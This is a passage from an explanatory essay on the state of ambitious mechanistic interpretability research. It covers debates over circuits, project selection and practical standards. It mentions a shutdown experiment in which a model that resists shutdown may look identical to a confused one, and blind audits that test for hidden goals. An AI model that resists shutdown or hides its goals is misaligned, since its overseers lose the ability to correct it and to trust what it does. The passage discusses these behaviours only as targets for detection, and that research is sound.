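*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher who worked on the weight-sparse networks, argues that the ambitious program is still viable. It reports that researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously, and argues that the work is worth continuing partly because understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening in a model. The shutdown experiment shows why this could matter. A confused model and one that resists shutdown when it can may behave identically on every prompt anyone tries, so telling them apart could require looking at the mechanism. Drori's results are a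 reason for caution, since a circuit that performs a task may not be the one the network uses.

Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. If neurons are already clean, researchers can skip untangling them and have AI agents run many experiments on the network itself.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one researcher objected to choosing projects by their expected impact within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used and would probably have achieved less if they had tried to plan for those uses. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. A third, who had been skeptical of the field for years, thought its disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable. The argument from Newton and Darwin is hard to assess because the people whose curiosity led nowhere are mostly forgotten.

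Nanda and colleagues think ambitious work can continue, but they want to judge it by its results on practical tasks instead of by how little error it leaves. Some ambitious work already meets this standard on a small scale. For example, researchers used the circuit for nested lists to correctly predict a failure that ordinary networks share. Blind audits already test whether researchers can find hidden goals. It is much harder to test whether they can show that a deployed model has no hidden goal, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.
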